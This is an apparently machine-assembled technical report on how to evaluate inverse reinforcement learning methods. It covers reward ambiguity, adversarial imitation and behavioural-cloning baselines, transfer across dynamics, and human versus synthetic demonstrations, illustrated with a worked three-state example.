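# Evaluating inverse reinforcement learning methods and the rewards they recover

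## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers and why scoring it is hard

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem arises when people can demonstrate good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, or when researchers want to study the preferences behind the behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the learned reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Economists have long studied the same problem under another name, for instance when they infer what workers value from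 the job offers they accept. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies IRL to payment fraud.

An IRL method returns a reward function, and anyone relying on it needs to know whether it is any good. Evaluators cannot look up the reward function of a person or an animal to check. Even when they wrote the reward and trained the demonstrating agent on it, the agent's behaviour is consistent with more than one reward function. How far behaviour narrows the possible reward functions is a mathematical question, and most of the choices in evaluating IRL depend on the answer.

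### The forward problem and its inverse

IRL research mostly models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which attaches a number to the step from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory, and the discounted return of the trajectory is

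$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state, and there may be several such policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a policy can earn the maximum expected return from the start and still choose badly in states it never reaches. They reserve "optimal" for policies that choose as well as possible in every state.

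The following example illustrates these definitions, and the rest of the report uses it too. Three states, A, B and C, are in a row from left to right. The agent can move left or right, but moving left in A or right in C leaves it where it is. It starts in B, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for each step that begins in C and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to go right to C and stay there. Starting from C, the discounted return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From B, the first step has a reward of 0, so the optimal value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and from A it is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

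IRL starts with an MDP without its reward function and a set of trajectories from an agent or person called the demonstrator, or expert. Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains those trajectories. The true reward is the function that the demonstrator was trained on or is assumed to pursue, and the recovered reward is the function that the IRL method returns.

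"Best explains" only has meaning given an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. People make mistakes, so many methods assume a noisier demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$. Better actions are more likely, but every action is possible, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which leads to a similar exponential rule with a modified action value. Economists derive this second rule by assuming that each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the decision-maker observes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the entropy-bonus and random-shock models coincide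 under a standard normalisation, so observing states and actions cannot distinguish them.

### The main families of algorithms

Most IRL algorithms adjust the reward, then adjust a policy to do well on the current reward, and repeat until neither changes much (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). A run therefore produces both a recovered reward and an in-loop policy, the one trained alongside that reward. The in-loop policy can look good even when the recovered reward is poor, which is one reason evaluators sometimes train a new policy on the reward alone.

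Feature matching is the oldest of the families still in common use. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues show why this is enough for imitation. If the learner's vector of totals is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the values of their policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one. The learner then performs nearly as well as the expert even if the recovered weights are far from the true ones.

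Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also matches the expert's features, but picks the most random distribution over trajectories that does so. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the method chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. A causal version handles stochastic environments. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The payment-fraud work also builds on the maximum entropy model.

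Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards, where other methods return a single function. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 algorithm, which *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises, assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and samples plausible rewards.

Adversarial methods train a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's steps from the learner's, and use its output as the learner's reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this directly. If GAIL succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than output a probability of one half for every step. A constant reward can't rank one step above another, so GAIL is mainly a way to obtain a policy. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) adds structure to the classifier that is intended to let a usable reward be extracted after training.

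IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) learns a single action-value function $Q$ instead of training a classifier against a policy. $Q$ implies both a policy and a reward, since the reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of the next state. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites IQ-Learn as the efficient non-adversarial alternative.

Offline IRL learns from a fixed log, and the learner can't act in the environment or a simulator while it trains. Studies of animal behaviour from old recordings must be done this way. Zeng and colleagues designed a maximum-likelihood method for this setting in 2023. However, "offline" describes the data available to the learner more than how it infers a reward, and IQ-Learn can also run offline.

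### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same return and is optimal, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always includes the all-zero reward. Algorithms need an extra criterion to avoid choosing it. Maximum-margin methods, for example, prefer a reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Gammelli and colleagues note that the reward weights can still collapse to zero if the expert is suboptimal, because there may be no weights under which such an expert outperforms every other policy. Maximum margin planning therefore allows the expert to fall short of the margin but penalises the shortfall.

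The zero reward is a degenerate case, but informative rewards also have equivalents. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. Doubling the reward does make a noisy, Boltzmann-rational demonstrator choose better actions more often, which an observer could in principle detect, but halving $\beta$ at the same time restores the original behaviour exactly. The data therefore determine the reward's scale only relative to the amount of noise the method assumes.

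The third source of ambiguity, potential shaping, is less obvious and matters more for evaluation. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition function. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which every state has the same potential.

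Skalse and Abate list every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment. The changes are positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. The third kind also includes changing the reward of steps that can never happen. If only the optimal policies must stay the same, more changes are allowed, because the order of the other policies no longer matters.

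More data does not remove this ambiguity. Kang restates a theorem that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with a known amount of noise, two rewards over states and actions produce the same behaviour in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Even an observer who knew the exact probability of every action in every state could not tell which of these shaped rewards the demonstrator has.

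Outside information can narrow the ambiguity in the recovered reward. Economists fix the reward of one action per state in advance, such as the cost of replacing the engine in a classic study of bus engines. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also resolve the ambiguity. AIRL tries to learn the split between reward and potential from the demonstrations themselves, by building its classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang's analysis found that this resolves the ambiguity only when the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are adequately connected and covered, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

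How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard behavioural models, it causes no problems when the recovered reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but they find no guarantee that the reward carries over to a new environment. Scoring a reward only in the original environment therefore won't show whether it transfers.

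The size of the difference between the recovered and true rewards is a poor score because it doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying the true reward in the three-state example by 100 changes it by 99 on every step begun in C but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that never differ by more than 0.02 but rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate make this argument against the ordinary Euclidean distance, and criticise a 2023 analysis of IRL's robustness by Hong and colleagues for using it. Arora and Doshi add that two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still lead to very different behaviour because of the few places where they disagree. A usable distance must first discount differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, which is the purpose of the reward pseudometrics discussed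 later.

### Two recovered rewards for the three-state example

In the example, an optimal demonstrator starts in B, steps right, and stays in C. It never enters A. Suppose two IRL methods return different reward functions.

Reward 1 is the true reward after potential shaping, with potentials of 0 in A, 5 in B and 10 in C. For example, the step from B to C has a true reward of 0 and a shaped reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 5 = 4$. Reward 2 depends only on the state where a step starts, and is 1.5 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C.

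| Step | True reward | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left, stays in A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A, right, to B | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| B, left, to A | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| B, right, to C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C, left, to B | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| C, right, stays in C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gap between the two plans from B is the same under Reward 1 and the true reward. Going right and staying in C totals 4 under Reward 1 and 9 under the true reward, while going left and staying in A totals −5 and 0. Reward 1 lowers both totals by 5, which cancels when the plans are compared, so the gap is 9 under either reward. A reader who looked only at Reward 1's column might wrongly conclude that the demonstrator simply likes moving right, because the column shows no reward for staying in C, the only thing rewarded under the true reward.

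Reward 2 equals the true reward on every step that starts in B or C, including every step the demonstrator took. It is wrong only in A, where there were no demonstrations to correct it. A method that fits a reward to recorded steps, without planning through the rest of the environment, can produce this wrong value by extrapolation. Demonstrations that started in A would provide the missing evidence. Reward 1, however, would explain any further demonstrations in this environment, at this discount factor, as well as the true reward does. Later sections score both functions, always with B as the start state and 0.9 as the discount factor.

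## Deciding whether to test imitation or reward recovery

An IRL method can succeed by producing a policy that behaves like the expert or by recovering a reward that captures what the expert pursues. Skalse and Abate point out that which of these matters depends on the application. Understanding the demonstrator requires inferring their actual preferences, while imitation only requires inferred preferences that help reproduce the behaviour. An evaluator has to choose which to test before running anything, because a method can succeed at either one and fail at the other.

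### A perfect imitator with an empty reward

GAIL, as Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe it, trains a learner to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is roughly how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Write $\rho_E(s,a)$ for the expert's occupancy and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the learner's. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of data from both, its best estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

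$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

When the learner matches the expert exactly, the discriminator's output $D$ is one half for every step that either of them takes. The reward is commonly computed as $-\log(1-D)$, which is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for each of those steps. In the three-state example, a learner that goes right and stays in C has copied the expert perfectly and receives 0.69 per step. Neither agent enters A, so the formula gives zero divided by zero there, and the reward in A depends on how the network extrapolates. If the output in A is also one half, every plan from B is worth 6.93, so a new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to go right.

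Real training runs stop before this point, so the discriminator is not yet flat, but its output still depends on the current learner. A step that the expert takes often scores below one half if the learner takes it even more often, no matter how much the expert values it.

AIRL avoids the problem because it does not use the discriminator's raw output as its reward. Its discriminator outputs $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a \mid s))$, where $f$ is a learned function and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's own probability of the action. An output of one half requires $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which still varies from action to action. Whether the reward term inside $f$ is correct depends on the conditions Kang identified.

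The opposite failure can happen without IRL. Suppose the example is extended to a row of 100 states, and the agent starts at the left-hand end with the true reward, which is 1 in the last state and 0 elsewhere. An agent that moves at random needs 9,900 steps on average to reach the last state. If each episode lasts 200 steps, it will almost never get there and will learn nothing, even though the reward is correct.

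Pan and colleagues describe how a method can score behaviour correctly and still fail to train an agent to reproduce it. Their method learns from demonstrators of unequal and unknown skill. It scores each state-action pair by the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy, then trains an agent to maximise an increasing function of that score. Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, the agent can sometimes get a higher return by repeatedly visiting a few high-scoring pairs than by following the full optimal behaviour. This is only an analogy for IRL, because the score is not the expert's true reward, but it shows why Pan and colleagues need extra conditions to prove anything about the policy after they have identified the score.

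### Three grades of recovery

A recovered reward can also be right to different degrees. It can match the true reward's ordering of all policies, match only its optimal policies, or match neither. The first two cases are the two kinds of equivalence that Skalse and Abate define.

Reward 1 and Reward 2 from the three-state example are at the two ends of this scale. Reward 3 falls between them and equals Reward 2 except in A, where it is 0.6 instead of 1.5. The table gives the discounted return of three plans from B under each reward.

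| Plan from B | True reward | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, stay in C | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Shuttle between B and C | 4.74 | −0.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Go left, stay in A | 0 | −5 | 5.4 | 13.5 |
| What matches the true reward | – | Full ordering | Optimal policies only | Neither |

Under Reward 3, moving right is still the best action in every state, so a perfect optimiser ends up in C. An imperfect optimiser might find only the other two plans, in which case it will choose settling in A, which has a true return of 0, over shuttling, which has a true return of 4.74. Matching the optimal policies is therefore enough only when the optimiser reliably finds them.

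These grades are all-or-nothing, but a reward that matches neither the ordering nor the optimal policies may still lead to a nearly optimal policy. STARC, a family of reward distances covered later, measures how far such a reward is from the true one.

Which grade a method can attain depends on the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that the exact action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator determine the full ordering in the environment where it acts, if the IRL method assumes the correct behavioural model. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour does not determine the ordering except in trivial cases, and it determines the optimal policies only if the demonstrator uses every optimal action when several tie. Mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how much worse those actions are than the optimal ones. For example, an optimal demonstrator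 would always go right under either the true reward or Reward 3, but a Boltzmann-rational one would go left in A more often under Reward 3 than under the true reward, because it would lose less reward by staying there.

### What each use requires

Copying behaviour in the same environment does not require recovering the reward, because the learned policy is enough. Training another agent there requires a reward that at least yields the right optimal policies, and ranking imperfect candidate policies requires one that orders all policies correctly.

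A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's next action under familiar conditions, but predicting what the demonstrator will do after the environment changes requires a reward that is still correct after the change.

A reward meant to explain behavior must do more than order policies correctly. Reward 1 orders every policy correctly, but its numbers are easy to misread. A method meant for explanation also needs a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards, and an evaluator should check whether the chosen reward would mislead the people who read it.

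A reward that ranks every policy correctly in one environment can still mislead after a single transition changes. Reward 1 ranked every policy correctly in the old environment. Suppose that moving right in C now carries the agent to A, and everything else stays the same. The best plan under the true reward is to shuttle between B and C, which returns 4.74. Now suppose that a method stored Reward 1 as one number for each state and action, so that moving right in C is still worth 0. The best plan under that reward is to always move right, circling from B to C to A and back, because the steps out of A and B are worth 4.5 and 4. The true return of that plan is only 3.32.

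Skalse and Abate prove a much stronger result for all three standard behavioural models. If the dynamics change even slightly, some of the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour are as far apart as the STARC distance allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. One cause is that a reward may depend on the next state. For example, the step from C to A never happened during training, so no demonstration could constrain its reward. These results describe the worst case over all the rewards that fit, and a particular method may still return one that transfers.

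### Whether a reward must be able to train a new policy

Some researchers hold that a method has not learned a reward unless the reward can train a new policy. They argue that a reward's advantage over a policy is that someone can optimise it again, for a different robot or on a different road. A reward that works only with the policy it was trained with can't be reused this way, so it is only a training signal. GAIL's discriminator is the limiting case, because once it is flat it gives a new policy nothing to optimise. Relearning experiments, including those with the EvIL method, apply this standard by training a new agent on the frozen reward.

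Others reply that a user who only needs a policy may discard the reward. A company that wants one controller for one machine will deploy the controller, and the machine's performance does not depend on whether the recovered reward could train a second one. Relearning can also fail because of the reinforcement learner, as in the row of 100 states. The evaluator should therefore train the same learner on the true reward as a control, if the true reward is available.

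The relearning standard is right for any method whose developers present it as recovering preferences or transferring to new settings, but it is too strict for a method they offer only as a way to obtain a policy. Readers of published work should watch for claims of recovery supported only by the return of the in-loop policy, since that return can be perfect while the reward is flat. A method offered only for its policy also has to be judged against methods that never infer a reward.

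### Behavioural cloning as the baseline

Behavioural cloning is the simplest of these competing methods. It treats the demonstrations as labelled data and trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. It needs no simulator or reinforcement learning. In the three-state example, it learns to go right in B and C and earns the full return of 9, while an agent that optimises Reward 2 goes left and earns 0.

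The traditional objection to cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no data and is likely to make another mistake. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $R$ the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrated trajectories and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. The standard analysis bounds the return lost to cloning by a multiple of $RH\log|\Pi|/n$. If the reward at each step can be up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$.

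Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can do much better if it minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrated steps. For a deterministic expert $\pi^*$ and a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ with expected returns $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

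The bound does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.14 whether the task lasts 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof works with whole trajectories instead of single steps. The learner can lose at most $R$, and only on trajectories where it disagrees with the expert. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever one is acting. A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's trajectories will therefore rarely disagree on its own trajectories, and the bound on its loss needs no extra factor for episode length.

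The result has conditions, and several of them often fail in practice:

- The learner's policy class must contain the expert's policy.
- The total reward must stay bounded as episodes get longer. If each step can be worth up to 1, the bound grows linearly with the horizon.
- The complexity of the policy class, measured by $\log|\Pi|$, must not grow with the horizon. This is plausible when one network acts at every step. A separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of $H$.
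- The expert must be deterministic. With a random expert the error generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if each step can be worth up to 1, the number of trajectories needed can grow with $H^2$.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates for every policy class, even if it can query the expert during training. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, which satisfies the first condition by design. In a task where the agent had to close open brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

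This leaves room for IRL to do better than cloning. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work with improved horizon dependence for learners that know the dynamics or can practise in the environment without querying the expert again. IRL methods usually have this access, which cloning does not use. A comparison should therefore report how much practice the IRL method had, because its advantage may come from the simulator rather than from inferring a reward.

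*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the 2024 analysis, tests that analysis's conditions with an expert who takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The learner sees only this noisy expert but has to match the clean one. The paper proves that the number of trajectories needed offline grows with $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. With 5% noise, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, such learners clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and roughly matched it when the expert was clean. Ordinary IRL can't query the expert this way, so these results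 count against cloning from noisy data without showing that IRL would do better. The paper also mentions an explanation from earlier work that cloning does poorly in practice because the learner often can't represent the expert's policy, for example when a human demonstrator sees more than the robot does.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, cause a different problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in apparently benign control systems with simple experts. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns without interaction can avoid this growth, which would include offline IRL. Cloning does avoid it when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)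 explains that fitting the expert's actions only ensures that the learned policy matches the expert close to the expert's own trajectories. Rounding continuous actions to a finite set gives an intermediate result. For cloning with the logarithmic loss, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves an error bound that grows with the square of the horizon, assuming stable dynamics and smooth policies. It also proves lower bounds that generally match.

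These are also worst cases. Cloning showed no compounding of errors on Walker2d, which has continuous actions. An evaluator therefore can't predict from theory how well cloning will do on a given benchmark, and has to run it with the logarithmic loss and the same demonstrations. A paper that omits cloning because "errors compound" leaves out the baseline most likely to match or beat its method.

### When demonstrations can identify a transferable reward

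The strongest reason to recover a reward is to use it in environments with different dynamics, because a cloned policy can't adapt when the dynamics change. Demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee that the recovered reward will transfer, but demonstrations from several environments sometimes can, and the three-state example shows how.

Assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, and that a noisy demonstrator with a known level of noise reveals its exact action probabilities. The original environment then determines the reward up to a choice of potentials $\Phi(A)$, $\Phi(B)$ and $\Phi(C)$. Now watch the same demonstrator in the altered environment, where moving right in C leads to A. The recovered reward has to fit both environments. The five unaltered steps force the potentials to be the same in both, and the altered step then requires

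$$0.9\,\Phi(C) - \Phi(C) = 0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(C),$$

so $\Phi(A) = \Phi(C)$. The potential of B is still free, so some ambiguity remains. If moving left in A also leads to B in the second environment, the same reasoning gives $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B)$. All three potentials are then equal, and the only thing left undetermined is a harmless constant added to every reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough in general, citing Cao and colleagues and two later analyses. The first alteration in the example was not different enough. Villin and colleagues ask which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs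 a skilled operator for every demonstration.

Their method chooses environments from a fixed list of dynamics. It aims to minimise the largest loss of true value, across the list, when an agent optimises the recovered reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the weights. Changes that don't affect behaviour in an environment, such as potential shaping, can't be detected there. The method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.

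Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. Dynamics outside the list add an error that comes from aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from one environment or from a list of 10, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of true value, multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments differed from one another evenly or unevenly.

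| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than cloning, even though it could optimise its reward again for each new environment and the clone could not adapt. GAIL, whose reward was also used here to train new policies, did worst. This would follow from the flat-discriminator argument, but poor training could also produce it. On the even list, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments. Choosing them actively mattered much more on the uneven list. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method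 did about equally well in those environments.

In a second test with 100 small mazes, active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes that the expert could not solve. Because the noisy expert could not reach any goal in these mazes, it wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

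The variant without the first phase did best in both tests, but the proof does not cover it. The experiments used simulated experts that satisfied the method's assumptions, in environments small enough to solve exactly. Applying the idea to people or large simulators would require an approximate version that does not exist yet. An evaluator who has only a log from one setting, such as animal behavior or traffic on one road, can't choose the dynamics. Any claim that the reward will transfer then depends on assumptions about its form. The evaluator should ask for those assumptions and for a test under changed dynamics.

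## Choosing between trained agents and people as demonstrators

Most IRL experiments take their demonstrations from a trained agent instead of a person. The evaluator picks a simulated task with a built-in reward, trains an agent on that reward, and records what the agent does. Since the evaluator knows the true reward, every result can be scored against it, and producing more demonstrations takes only computing time. Training also pushes the agent towards the highest return, so the agent behaves roughly as most IRL methods assume.

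Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* to compare reward formulas for adversarial methods. For each task, they trained an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, recorded 10 successful episodes and kept every 20th step. Their simulated robot episodes last 1,000 steps, so each learner saw about 500 state-action pairs. Anyone who plans to use such a method with human demonstrations needs to know whether the results carry over.

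### How people differ from trained agents

People may pause during a demonstration to think about their next action, an example given in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a person idles for nine of every ten steps in some state. A method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sets $e^{\beta(Q_{\text{idle}} - Q_{\text{act}})} = 9$ and estimates that idling is worth about $2.2/\beta$ more than acting. A cloned policy that always takes its most probable action will idle and never leave the state.

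The pause is one example of a more general problem: people may do different things in the same state. One driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and a learner that fits the average steers into it. People's actions also depend on what they remember. Someone who has failed to open a door twice may push harder the third time, although the door and the hand are where they were before. Most IRL methods assume a policy that depends only on the current state, so they cannot represent this effect of memory.

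People also decide for themselves when a task is finished. In the human recordings that Orsini and colleagues used, the demonstrator could stop at any time, and some episodes lasted more than 200 steps, but the learner had to continue for exactly 200. The learner therefore could not always match the person's distribution of states, however good the algorithm was.

Finally, the person may not be pursuing the reward that the simulator logs. In the door-opening task, the simulator gives the most reward when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier. Orsini and colleagues still consider the logged reward a reasonable measure of the learned policy. It is a worse measure of the recovered reward, because a method that correctly inferred that the person wanted to open the door far enough to get through would score lower.

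Skill also varies, both between people and within a single trajectory. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that a trajectory may contain good decisions in some phases and poor ones in others. Methods that give each trajectory one quality weight can't separate the good decisions from the poor ones.

### A large comparison of human and synthetic demonstrations

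Orsini and colleagues built one adversarial imitation program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the design of the discriminator. They used it to train over 500,000 agents on 10 tasks, each combining an environment with a type of demonstrator. Five tasks used simulated walking and running robots, with demonstrations from agents trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other five used Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail, with demonstrations from the public D4RL collection. The door and hammer environments each had one synthetic and one human dataset, while pen had only a synthetic one. Every task had 11 demonstration trajectories, and the learners saw every 20th state-action pair from them.

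In the first of two main stages, Orsini and colleagues sampled 12,083 random configurations per task, varying 57 settings. They then removed clearly poor options and sampled another 25,334 per task, varying 43 settings. They base most of their conclusions on this second stage. They evaluated each agent 10 times during training, for 50 episodes each time, and averaged the true returns, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level late. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

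To compare two reward formulas, Orsini and colleagues reported the 95th percentile of the scores from all configurations that used each one. The chance that 13 random configurations all score below this level is $0.95^{13}$, or about one half, so the percentile estimates the best score a user could expect from a formula after trying roughly 13 random settings of everything else. This is fairer than comparing the formulas at a single setting, which might suit one of them better. But it assumes that the user can identify the best of the 13 runs, which Orsini and colleagues did using the true reward.

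The best choices depended on whether trained agents or people gave the demonstrations. The AIRL reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, did best with synthetic demonstrations if the program corrected for differences in episode length. The GAIL reward, $-\log(1-D)$, did best with human ones. Human data also needed more regularisation, meaning constraints that stop the discriminator from memorising its training examples. It worked better with smaller discriminators trained at lower learning rates. Showing the discriminator actions as well as states helped on most synthetic tasks but hurt with human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect it hurt because the learner, which had to fit its episode into 200 steps, often needed to move at a different speed from the person.

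Here, "AIRL reward" refers only to the formula. Orsini and colleagues treat AIRL's shaping term and policy-dependent discriminator as separate options. They evaluate the policy trained during the adversarial loop, but they don't test the recovered reward.

### Why the GAIL reward may suit human data

The proposed explanation is that the two reward formulas make the learner minimise different divergences. With an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, a learner trained on the GAIL reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy and the expert's, which is at most $\log 2$. A learner trained on the AIRL reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its occupancy to the expert's, which is infinite if the learner ever visits a state that the expert never visits.

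| Discriminator's probability that the step is the expert's | AIRL reward | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Suppose a person opens the door in 120 steps of a 200-step episode and stops. The learner still has to act for the other 80 steps, perhaps in states the person never visited. The AIRL reward may then be a large penalty at each of those steps, while the GAIL reward is zero. If the demonstrator is a trained agent instead, the learner can match the whole episode, so this problem doesn't arise.

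Orsini and colleagues suspect this but did not test it separately. They also warn that two environments are too few for general conclusions. Another difficulty is that their human demonstrators scored much lower than the synthetic ones.

| Environment | Random policy | Synthetic demonstrator | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | −56 | 2,882 | 796 |
| Hammer | −274 | 12,794 | 3,071 |

Some of the human hammer episodes had such low returns that Orsini and colleagues doubt they were successful. The source of the demonstrations, their quality and the stopping rule changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them reversed the ranking. Demonstrations from a weaker trained agent with the same return as the person, and the same freedom to stop, would help separate these factors. The study shows that a ranking of algorithms on synthetic data can fail to hold on human data,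 but it is weak evidence that the GAIL reward is generally the right choice for human demonstrations.

### Newer evidence

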